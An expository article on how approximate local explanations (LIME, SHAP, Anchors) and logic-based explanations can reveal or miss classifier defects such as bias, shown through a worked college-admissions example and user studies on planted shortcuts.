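# Explaining Classifier Defects: Formal Logic Compared with Approximate Local Explanations

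## What a classifier defect is and what an explanation of it must show

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A bank may use one to approve or refuse loan applications, and a clinic may use one to turn test results into diagnoses. Most classifiers are now built by machine learning, in which a training procedure fits the program to past examples and nobody writes the decision rules by hand. Faults are therefore hard to find, because there is often no readable rule to inspect. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain the outputs of such programs, have developed two broad families of methods. Approximate local methods sample the classifier's answers around one input and estimate which parts of that input mattered. Logic-based methods translate the classifier into a formula and prove statements about it. How much either can reveal about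 a fault depends on the type of fault and on what one wants to know about it.

### Classifiers and their inputs

A classifier can be treated as a function that takes an instance (one particular input) and returns a class (its prediction or decision). An instance has a value for each feature, which is a variable such as income, age or the result of a blood test. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives an example with three medical tests, each positive or negative, and two classes, pregnant and not pregnant. Internally, the classifier computes a probability of pregnancy from the test results and answers yes when that probability reaches 0.90. But there are only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of results, so a table of eight rows can list the classifier's answer for every instance.

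The input space is the set of all instances that the feature values allow. If feature i takes its values from a set Dᵢ, the input space is the product D₁ × … × Dₘ, and the classifier is a function κ from that product to the set of classes. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use this definition and note that one could in principle write such a function out as a table, though its size may make this infeasible. A black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible versions, a 78-digit number. Nearly all of them look like static, but the input space includes every combination of values, even those no one will ever encounter.

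### Four kinds of defect

In software engineering, a program has a bug when it departs from its requirements. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, applies this idea to learned systems and defines a bug, or defect, as an imperfection that causes "a discordance between the existing and the required conditions". A classifier is therefore defective only relative to a stated requirement. People may state different requirements, so two people can agree on everything a classifier does and still disagree about whether it has a defect. A later survey, *Fairness Testing* (2022), makes this point about discrimination, where the conditions a system must meet depend on the definition of fairness its developers adopt. Zhang and colleagues found no firm consensus on such a definition.

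This section distinguishes four kinds of classifier defect. The first is dependence on a feature that the classifier should not use, often a protected feature such as gender, race or religion. A lending program has this defect if it rejects a woman's application but would have approved the same application from a man. The defect can be common. Zhang and colleagues cite a testing tool, Themis, that detected discrimination by gender, marital status or race for as many as 77.2% of the individuals in the datasets its users applied it to. The unwanted feature can also be spurious, meaning that it happened to correlate with the right answer in the training examples, as when an animal classifier relies on the background of the photograph.

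The most familiar classifier defect is a wrong prediction. In October 2025, a gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of chips for a firearm. Armed police handcuffed and searched four teenagers, according to the lawsuit that the students filed in November 2026 and that Kelleher describes in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that the state's inspector general for education found 99 percent of the alerts in the county's schools to be false. Because guns in schools are rare, even a fairly accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, so its error rate across everything it scans can be much lower than 99 percent. Zhang and colleagues define correctness as the probability that a prediction matches the true class on future data, so one error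 is a defect in that prediction but does not necessarily put the whole classifier below its requirement.

Sometimes nobody can be sure of the right answer for any single input, but people know a rule that the answers should obey. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) gives the example of a bank that, if it approves one loan applicant, should also approve another who differs only in having a higher income. A classifier that would approve the first applicant and refuse the second breaks this rule, even if each decision looks defensible alone.

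A classifier can also be fragile, meaning that a trivial change to the input changes its answer, as when a few specks of dust make it read a scanned 1 as a 2. For a single instance x, Zhang and colleagues require that every input x′ within a distance δ of x get the same prediction as x. Darwiche instead counts the smallest number of features that must be flipped to change the decision, and reports a comparison of two neural networks that tell the digits 1 and 2 apart in 16-by-16 images. The networks had the same architecture and differed only in the random seed used for training. Their test accuracies were close, at 98.18% and 96.93%, but the number of pixels needed to flip the answer averaged 11.77 for one network and 3.62 for the other, a difference that the accuracies did not reveal. These averages cover all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, including static, so they only indirectly measure how the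 networks would handle dust on a real digit.

A wrong prediction is the only defect that cannot be detected without knowing the true answer, which is often hard to get because people tend to build learned systems for questions they cannot already answer. The other defects can be found by comparing the classifier's answers on two related inputs or by checking its answers against a rule, so a method that can search the input space can look for them without labelled data.

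### A small admissions classifier

A toy example is enough to show most of this. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, describe a college-admissions classifier, C3, with four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a good grade point average (G), passed the entrance exam (E), is male (M), and comes from a rich hometown (R). C3 admits anyone with a good GPA who also meets at least one of the other three conditions. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the formula for admission is

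G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R)

M and R are protected. Four applicants, all with good grades, show how C3 behaves:

| Applicant | Good GPA (G) | Passed exam (E) | Male (M) | Rich hometown (R) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | yes | no | yes | yes | admit |
| Lisa | yes | yes | no | yes | admit |
| Scott | yes | no | yes | no | admit |
| Nancy | yes | no | no | no | refuse |

C3 rejects only Nancy. Darwiche and Hirth introduce her as similar to Bob but not from a rich hometown, although the values they list for her also differ from his in gender. Removing only Bob's rich hometown gives Scott, whom C3 admits because he is male. Changing only Bob's gender gives an applicant the paper calls Heather (G, ¬E, ¬M, R), whom C3 admits because of her hometown. C3's decision changes from Bob's admission to Nancy's rejection only when both protected features change. Testing C3 by changing one feature of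 Bob's application at a time would therefore not reveal that gender or hometown affects its decisions.

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could reverse it, and a classifier biased if at least one of its possible decisions is biased. C3 has 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs, few enough to check by hand, and only the decisions on Bob, Scott, Heather and Nancy are biased. The decision on Lisa is unbiased because her grades and exam result get her admitted regardless of her gender and hometown. If every applicant with good grades had also passed the exam, a college could use C3 for years without making a biased decision, but the classifier would still be biased.

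The same formula can have other defects when judged against other requirements. Suppose the college's policy is to admit exactly the applicants who have good grades and passed the exam. Then the admissions of Bob and Scott are wrong predictions, and they also break the rule that nobody gets in without the exam. The formula does satisfy the rule that passing the exam never hurts an applicant, because E appears in it only in the applicant's favour. Fragility is harder to judge, because changing G alone turns every admission into a refusal, but few would call that a defect, since grades ought to count. The number of features that must change to flip a decision means little until someone has decided which changes are trivial.

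### Existence, features and causes

Someone who suspects a defect may want to know whether it exists, which features expose it, or what caused it. These questions require different evidence, and an explanation that answers one can be useless for another.

Whether a defect exists depends on the classifier's behaviour, and a single pair of inputs can prove that one does. Scott and Nancy differ only in gender, and C3 admits one and refuses the other, so C3 is biased. Proving the absence of a defect is harder because the proof must cover every input. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) calls a classifier definite with respect to a set of features X if its decision is independent of all the features outside X. To prove an admissions classifier unbiased, one would have to show that it is definite with respect to G and E alone. One also has to specify whether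 the question concerns a single decision or the whole classifier, since the decision about Lisa is unbiased even though C3 is biased.

The features that expose the defect depend on the instance. M exposes it for Scott, while M and R together expose it for Bob. An explanation for Bob that listed only his GPA would be right that the GPA mattered but would not reveal the bias. The school case shows why people ask which features led to a prediction even when it is clearly wrong. The four students are Black, so the false alarm raised the suspicion that the detector had reacted to their race. The inspector general found no evidence of that and said that the system had picked up the position of one student's hand as he held an item, according to the local television report that Kelleher cites. If so, the defect was a wrong prediction without a forbidden dependence on race, and retraining the detector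 to ignore race would not have prevented it. The handling of the alert also failed. The New Republic recounts that reviewers had already cancelled it when the school principal passed on a screenshot that reached the police.

The cause of a defect lies in whatever gave the classifier its function. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking in the training data, the learning program, and the framework, which is the software library the program runs on. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) works through a case in which a programmer trains a classifier to separate vehicles from animals and finds that it labels cars as animals. Her code is correct, but the training set contains errors. She tries changing one training label at a time and retraining, but the classifier stays the same, so she has to change several labels at once to find out which are jointly responsible. A list of the features in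 the misclassified picture would not have led her to those labels. Similarly, the formula for C3 doesn't show how M and R came to be in it. Past admissions data may have favoured rich men, or a designer may have included the features deliberately. Darwiche and Hirth mention in a footnote that a feature may not have been protected yet when the classifier was designed, in which case only the requirement changed.

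Researchers who work with logic have mostly asked about features. In a tutorial, Darwiche asks what the reason for a decision is, which minimal aspects of the instance guarantee it, and which minimal changes would lead to a different one. In *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*, an applicant called Alice asks which of her features led to the decision, which changes would make a difference, and whether the decision is biased. Her question about bias is about whether a defect exists, but neither she nor Darwiche asks how the classifier came to behave as it does.

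### Approximate and logic-based explanations

An approximate local explanation explains one prediction using sampled inputs or a simpler stand-in for the classifier, called a surrogate model, without proof that the explanation is correct. LIME, SHAP and Anchors are the best-known methods. According to *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019), many methods learn a linear surrogate that stays close to the original classifier and use it to assign importance to the features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) distinguishes two forms of output: feature attribution, used by LIME and SHAP, which gives every feature a number for its relative importance, and feature selection, used by Anchors, which picks a set of features chosen to explain the prediction. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) notes that all three methods are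 model-agnostic, meaning that they use only the classifier's answers and ignore its internal workings. People can therefore use them on almost any classifier, including one whose owner keeps its workings secret.

A logic-based explanation is a statement about the classifier, proved from a logical description of it. "Anyone with a good GPA and a passed exam gets in, whatever their other features" is one such statement about C3, and the two features it names form a "sufficient reason" for Lisa's admission. The approach extends to many classifiers that work with numbers and probabilities because, as Darwiche observes, these often implement a discrete decision function, which one can write as a formula or circuit with exactly the same behaviour. A solver, a program that decides whether any input can satisfy a given formula, can then check the statement. The proof covers every possible input,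 including those nobody thought to try. Létoffé and colleagues also count a weaker variant, which applies the logical definitions to a sample of the model's behaviour, so its proofs hold only for that sample. Marques-Silva, who develops logic-based methods himself, calls the approximate ones non-rigorous. They come without proof, but how often this leads anyone to miss a real defect is an empirical question.

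## How LIME, SHAP and Anchors work, and how a defect can drop out

LIME, SHAP and Anchors all alter the instance in many ways and record the classifier's outputs. LIME fits a linear formula to those outputs, SHAP averages each feature's effect on the output, and Anchors searches for a rule under which the output almost never changes. C3, the admissions classifier G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R), has only 16 possible applicants, so we can work out by hand what each method would return with unlimited samples. If the bias is still hard to find in those results, sampling error cannot be the reason.

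### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), based on the idea that a complicated classifier may behave simply near a single instance. LIME describes the instance as a list of 1s and 0s, where 1 means a component keeps its original value and 0 means it does not. In a text the components are words, and in a picture they are patches of similar pixels. In a table, LIME divides numerical features into ranges, so an explanation gives a range such as "between 1.5 and 7.8", an example from *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020).

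LIME then turns off switches at random, which produces an altered instance z, and obtains the classifier's output f(z). It gives each z a weight that depends on how close z is to the original instance x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls as z moves away from x. Finally LIME chooses the linear formula g that minimises the weighted squared error over all the samples,

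Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is the row of switches for z. The formula may use at most K features, because nobody can take in hundreds of weights at once. Finding the best K exactly is too slow, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the weights of the survivors. Those weights are the explanation. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

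For C3, consider the simplified case in which LIME samples each of the 16 applicants once, weights them all equally and keeps all four features. Let f be 1 for admission and 0 for refusal, and let each feature be 1 for yes and 0 for no. The best linear fit is

g = −3/16 + (7/8)G + (1/8)E + (1/8)M + (1/8)R

One can check these coefficients by counting. Since every combination of features occurs once, a feature's coefficient is the admission rate with the feature minus the rate without it. C3 admits 7 of the 8 applicants with a good GPA and none of the others, so the coefficient for GPA is 7/8. It admits 4 of the 8 men and 3 of the 8 women, so the coefficient for gender is 1/8. Of the eight pairs of applicants who differ only in gender, C3 reaches different decisions for only one pair, Scott and Nancy.

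The fit looks good. Its R², the share of the variation in f that g accounts for, is 52/63, or about 0.83. If g ≥ 0.5 counts as admission, g agrees with C3 on 15 of the 16 applicants. The exception is Nancy, whom C3 refuses although her g is 11/16. Hers is the only biased refusal, and if C3 admitted her, none of its decisions would be biased. With this threshold, g admits exactly the applicants with a good GPA, so a college that followed it would be unbiased.

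An auditor learns more from the weights than from the rule. M and R each get 1/8, which gives an auditor who knows that both should be zero a reason to look further. But E also gets 1/8, and nothing in the explanation shows that the three features can substitute for one another. If K is 1, the explanation keeps only G. R² then falls only to 7/9, or about 0.78, and g still agrees with C3 on the same 15 applicants, so the measures of fit give little warning that M and R are missing.

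### SHAP

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the feature values of the instance as the players and the classifier's output as the winnings. They need to say what a partial team would win, that is, what the output is when one knows only some of the features. Their answer is the expected output when the features in a set S have the instance's values and the rest vary:

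v(S) = E[f(z) | z_S = x_S]

For Bob, if all 16 applicants are equally likely, v is 7/16 when S is empty, 7/8 when S contains only his good GPA, and 1 when S contains everything. The score of feature i is then a weighted average of the change in v when i joins S, taken over every set S that lacks i. With F for the set of all features,

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Suppose we reveal the applicant's features one at a time. With these weights, φᵢ is the average change in the expected output when feature i is revealed, taken over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and v(∅), a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They prove that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values combine this property with two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls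 when the classifier changes to rely on it at least as much as before.

The number of sets doubles with every feature, so exact computation soon becomes impractical. Kernel SHAP, the version for arbitrary classifiers, samples some of the sets and estimates the scores with a weighted regression much like LIME's. The weight of a set of s out of n features is (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, this is 1/4 for sets of one or three features and 1/8 for pairs, so an applicant who shares one feature with Bob counts as much as one who shares three, whereas LIME's kernel would give the closer applicant more weight.

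With all 16 applicants equally likely, the exact scores for Bob and Lisa are:

| Applicant | G | E | M | R | Sum of M and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob (no exam, male, rich hometown) | 91/192 | −5/192 | 11/192 | 11/192 | 22/192 |
| Lisa (passed exam, female, rich hometown) | 91/192 | 11/192 | −5/192 | 11/192 | 6/192 |

Each row adds up to 9/16, the difference between the average output, 7/16, and the output for an admission, 1. R scores 11/192, or about 0.06, in both rows, although Bob's admission is biased and Lisa's is not. The table below shows how R's score is calculated and why it is the same for both. Each row is a set of features already known, and the last two columns give the change in expected output after also learning that the hometown is rich.

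| Known features | Weight | Change for Bob | Change for Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| G | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| E | 1/12 | 1/8 | 0 |
| M | 1/12 | 0 | 1/8 |
| G, E | 1/12 | 1/4 | 0 |
| G, M | 1/12 | 0 | 1/4 |
| E, M | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| G, E, M | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 11/192 | 11/192 |

The two columns contain the same numbers in a different order. Bob's hometown stops mattering once we know that he is male, and Lisa's stops mattering once we know that she passed the exam. Because gender is protected and the exam is not, this difference makes one decision biased and the other unbiased, but the weighted sum does not preserve it.

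An auditor who already suspects M and R can add their scores, which gives 22/192 for Bob and 6/192 for Lisa. But this comparison isn't a general test for bias. For a woman with good grades who passed the exam and doesn't come from a rich hometown, M and R score −11/192 each, so their sum is as far from zero as Bob's, yet her admission is unbiased. Non-zero scores do show that C3 uses both features somewhere. The scores are much further from zero for Nancy, at −45/192 each for E, M and R. That is nearly the size of the 51/192 for her GPA, so an auditor who happened to ask about Nancy would find the bias hard to miss.

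### Anchors

The authors of LIME later became dissatisfied with linear explanations, partly because a user cannot tell which other instances the weights apply to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced them with if-then rules. An anchor is a set A of the instance's feature values that nearly always brings the same prediction with it, whatever the other features are. Its precision is the probability that an altered instance z gets the same prediction as x when z keeps the values in A:

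prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A)

Anchors accepts a rule if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Since it can only estimate precision from samples, it requires the rule to meet this threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. A rule that fixes every feature of the instance would be precise but apply to no other instance, a problem that *Nothing Else Matters*, a workshop paper (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), had already raised. Anchors therefore prefers acceptable rules with high coverage, the share of instances to which a rule applies.

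The basic search starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the feature value that gives the highest estimated precision, until the rule passes the threshold. To save queries, it concentrates its samples on two candidates, the one with the best average so far and another that could still turn out better. It stops sampling them when the better one is ahead by a sufficient margin.

For Bob, the four one-feature rules are "good GPA" (precision 7/8), "male" (1/2), "rich hometown" (1/2) and "no exam" (3/8). The search picks "good GPA" first and continues because 7/8 is below the 0.95 threshold. Adding either "male" or "rich hometown" raises the precision to 1, so Anchors returns one of those two-feature rules. Both are correct and name a protected feature. For Nancy, the search ends with "no exam, not male, not from a rich hometown", which exposes the bias completely. For Lisa, it can return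 "good GPA and passed the exam" or "good GPA and rich hometown". Both have precision 1, so sampling noise determines whether the explanation includes a protected feature.

Anchors therefore does better than the linear fit on C3. It has also revealed objectionable features in less artificial settings. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a model that predicts whether former prisoners will be re-arrested, and one of the anchors included the conditions "male" and "black". They concluded that it would be unfair to use the model for bail decisions.

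Success on C3 depends on how many alternatives the formula contains. Suppose applicants with a good GPA could get in by meeting any one of five conditions instead of three, with M and R still among them. Only 1 in 32 applicants with a good GPA would meet none of the five. The rule "good GPA" would then have precision 31/32, or about 0.97, and the search would stop there. An applicant who got in only through his gender and hometown would be told that his grades were the reason. Raising τ to 0.99 would fix this case, but with seven alternatives the rule would pass that threshold too.

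Darwiche and Hirth use the word "optimistic" for a rule like this, which contains only part of what is needed to force the decision. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) defines an exact counterpart of an anchor as the smallest set of features that, once fixed, keeps the decision the same whatever values the other features take. "Good GPA" would fail that test with either five alternatives or fifty.

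### Why the revealing features go missing

Each additional alternative halves the share of applicants who can expose the bias. With nineteen alternatives, there would be 20 features and 1,048,576 possible applicants, only one of whom would have a good GPA and be refused. LIME with 5,000 uniform samples would miss that applicant more than 99 percent of the time. Five thousand is a normal sample size. The original LIME paper used it for its timings, and so did *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a comparison of LIME and SHAP. The audit *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) capped Kernel SHAP at 512 sets, which covers every set only if there are nine features or fewer.

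More samples would eventually include the rare applicant, but Anchors would still return the rule as long as counterexamples made up less than 5 percent of its samples. The effect is most extreme when one class is rare. If more than 95 percent of instances belong to the common class, the empty rule, which contains no features, is precise enough to explain any prediction of that class. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) reports that anchors contained on average 0.19 features on a credit-card data set and 0.16 on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits.

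A linear model has a different problem, which more samples cannot fix. In C3, gender matters only when an applicant has good grades, failed the exam and doesn't come from a rich hometown. A linear formula cannot express that condition and has to give M one weight for every applicant. It can much more easily show a defect that doesn't depend on other features. In an example from the original LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy, and LIME revealed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". "Posting" counted towards atheism more or less regardless of the other words, so a single weight could represent its effect.

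Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist where the classifier is highly non-linear even near the instance, and suggest reporting how well the formula fits. Later evidence gives reason to doubt that a fit statistic offers much protection. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* compared different ways of representing numerical features and found that LIME's R² stayed essentially constant while the weights changed. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) measure the share of nearby instances on which the simple model and the classifier disagree, and regard a low share as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation. For C3 that share is only 1/16, but the identity of the one applicant they disagree on makes it less reassuring. A larger sample does not reliably help either. In *Probabilistic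 Linear Explanations* (2026), LIME's error was no lower with 100,000 samples than with 500 on two of the four data sets, *COMPAS* and *Adult*.

SHAP doesn't assume that the classifier is linear, but it reduces a feature's effects in many contexts to one average. Half of the contexts in which Bob's hometown could matter already include his gender, and they all contribute zero. Effects with opposite signs can also cancel, and Létoffé and colleagues give an example in which the only feature that can change the prediction gets a score of exactly zero. Averaging can also give non-zero scores to features that didn't affect the prediction. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes a model that uses one pair of features when a sixth feature is negative and another pair when it is positive. When the sixth feature is negative, the unused pair generally still gets non-zero scores,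 because some of the contexts leave the sixth feature open. This happens even when the scores are computed exactly and the features are independent. An auditor could therefore investigate a protected feature that had no influence on the decision, or overlook one that did.

LIME's kernel is supposed to prevent this kind of mixing by keeping the explanation local. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) argues that a common sampling method still tends to let features that matter everywhere hide those with a local influence, as GPA does in C3. According to *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), the kernel may hardly distinguish near from far in data with many features, because all the samples are at roughly the same distance from the instance. Assuming equal weights is then less artificial than it may seem.

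Narrowing the kernel doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an applicant's weight halves with each feature on which he differs from Bob. LIME's weighting formula gives roughly this result for four yes-or-no features if D² counts the differences and σ² has the default value for tables, which *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives as 0.75√d for d features. The coefficients of M and R rise from 1/8 to 4/27 (about 0.15), but the formula still wrongly admits Nancy. If the weight instead falls a hundredfold with each difference, they drop to about 0.01. The same paper finds that in the limit of a very narrow kernel, LIME becomes leave-one-out, which changes a single feature at a time. M and R would then both score zero for Bob, because he is still admitted if either one changes alone. For Nancy, the narrow kernel instead moves the coefficients of E, M and R towards 1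 and that of G towards zero.

The width matters this much in mathematical analyses of LIME too. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that LIME finds the right features when the classifier is linear, but also that poor parameter choices can make it miss important ones. For tables, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that a coefficient can vanish at particular widths, and proves that a feature the classifier never uses gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. A weight clearly above the noise is therefore good evidence that the classifier uses the feature somewhere, but a weight of zero is much weaker evidence that the classifier ignores it.

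A feature can receive a score and still drop out when the list is shortened. The credit-risk system in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) passes the four highest-ranked features to a language model, which writes the explanation. But across 100 explained cases, the top five features carried only 67.4 percent of the total attribution, and it took eight to reach 80 percent. Which features make the cut also depends on the method. LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten, but the feature LIME ranked first, whether the applicant owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. A protected feature with a modest score could easily fall below a cutoff of four. Some implementations of Kernel SHAP also drop features during the computation, and *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* switched this step off so that every feature would get an estimate.

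The C3 figures so far assume that the 16 applicants are equally common. In practice, these methods sample from a distribution that somebody has chosen, often one based on existing data. For tabular data, Anchors keeps the values in the rule and copies the rest from a row of a validation set. If nine in ten applicants with good grades had passed the exam, and gender and hometown were evenly split, the precision of "good GPA" would rise from 0.875 to 0.975. Anchors would then accept the rule even with the original three alternatives. Similarly, if everyone in SHAP's background data had passed the exam, M and R would score zero for Lisa, and for Bob they would fall from 11/192 each to 6/192. Both results accurately describe typical applicants, but C3 treats the few who failed the exam unfairly.

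The samples also may not resemble anyone in the data. LIME generally changes features independently, and Kernel SHAP combines the instance's values with values from background rows, so both can produce combinations that never occur in practice. Lundberg and Lee list feature independence as an optional assumption that makes the expected output easier to compute, but it can give inaccurate scores when features depend on each other. An owner who controls both the classifier and the explanation method can also make explanations built on artificial samples look innocuous.

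## Experiments on finding known defects from local explanations

The calculations on C3 show that a local explanation can omit a defect. To measure how often people miss real defects, researchers build a classifier with a known defect, generate explanations, and check whether readers can find the defect from them. The results vary with the type of defect, and even more with whether the reader already suspects it.

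### Huskies and wolves

In 2016, LIME's inventors reported the best-known success. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever the image contained snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the patches behind each prediction.

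Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. This is a large change, but the conditions were favourable. The shortcut was visible and determined every prediction, so any of the ten photographs could reveal it. The students also knew from their course that classifiers pick up such shortcuts, and nearly half had guessed this one before seeing the explanations. No comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, so part of the improvement may have come from the second look.

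The same researchers also had some success with crowd workers who knew nothing about machine learning. The workers compared two versions of the newsgroup classifier that relied on words from message headers. One version was trained on the original messages, the other on messages with many of the misleading words removed. The original version did better on the standard test data (94.0 percent against 88.6) but worse on a new collection of web pages (57.3 percent against 69.0). After seeing explanations of at most six documents, the workers were good at choosing the version that would do better in the real world, whereas choosing by the standard test would have favored the wrong one.

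### Defects of different origins

Classifiers can have defects other than shortcuts. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted defects in the training data, in the model itself and in the inputs it received after training. They tested feature attribution methods on images, where an explanation is a heat map that shows how much each pixel mattered.

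To create the shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained a neural network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97 percent accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. A correct heat map should therefore highlight the background. They scored 15 methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on how closely their maps resembled an ideal one, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. LIME scored 0.59 and Kernel SHAP 0.58 against a map with all the importance on the background. The median was 0.60, and two other methods scored below 0.08. Every method scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient map, which took into account how each method explained the background alone. They concluded that the methods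 can diagnose this defect.

The methods did worse on wrong training labels. The researchers flipped 10 percent of the labels and compared heat maps of the same training picture from two models, one trained with the right label for that picture and one with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, so the maps gave little sign of the error. This isn't surprising, because a network can use the same parts of a dog picture whether it was trained to label it a dog or a bird. The cause lies in the training set, as it did when a programmer's classifier labelled cars as animals.

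To imitate a bug in the model, the researchers reset the network's weights to random values, layer by layer. Several methods that pass a modified signal backwards through the network produced almost the same map after the higher layers had been reset. LIME and SHAP are not methods of this kind. Finally, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks that had not been trained to classify them. For the network trained on birds and dogs, the LIME maps had a similarity of 0.72 to those from a network trained on clothing, but the correlation between the two pixel rankings was only 0.18. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed that the network was working on the wrong kind of picture.

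Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds, and heat maps from three methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings with the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model, 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the background shortcut, and 1, 2 and 1 for the model with wrong training labels. Most participants noticed that the maps for the shortcut model highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected the model with wrong training labels mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

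The heat maps therefore contributed little to the clearest rejections. The researchers caution that this may be due to the task, since people can often judge a dog's breed for themselves. An auditor of loan decisions usually cannot tell from a prediction whether it is wrong, so they might pay more attention to an explanation.

### Suspected and unsuspected defects

Scoring a heat map against a known background requires knowing where to look, but in practice a developer may not know that a shortcut exists. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted three shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each occurred with only one class, so the tag, for example, marked the hand X-rays of children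 before puberty. To confirm that a model had learned a shortcut, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the associated class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85 percent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 percent of the time for every shortcut.

The study tested four gradient-based attribution methods, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies in advance, and influence functions rank the training examples by their effect on a prediction. The study did not include LIME, SHAP or Anchors, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

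When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the similarity between the spurious model's heat map and a map of the tag alone was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treated scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and scores above 0.75 as high. But the heat maps of a normal model, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the hands and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dogs, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model uses it. The methods did poorly at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

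To imitate a developer who doesn't suspect the tag, the researchers used X-rays without it and compared the maps of the spurious and the normal model. High similarity would mean that the spurious model looked normal. Guided Backpropagation, one of the four attribution methods, scored 0.75 on the hands, but the other three scored only 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak similarity. The result is largely inconclusive because, although the maps differed, a developer would usually have no normal model to compare with, and a map of an X-ray without a tag cannot highlight the tag.

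A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, is more informative. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The participants rated dog classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5, with these medians:

| Group and model | SmoothGrad (attribution) | TCAV | Influence functions | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
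| Not warned, normal model | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Not warned, spurious model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Warned, normal model | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Warned, spurious model | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The explanations had some effect on people who had received no warning. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they rated the spurious model 3, a point lower than the normal one, while those without explanations rated both at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so they had not rejected the model. Only warned participants with TCAV rated it below 3, and TCAV requires the user to name the suspected concept first.

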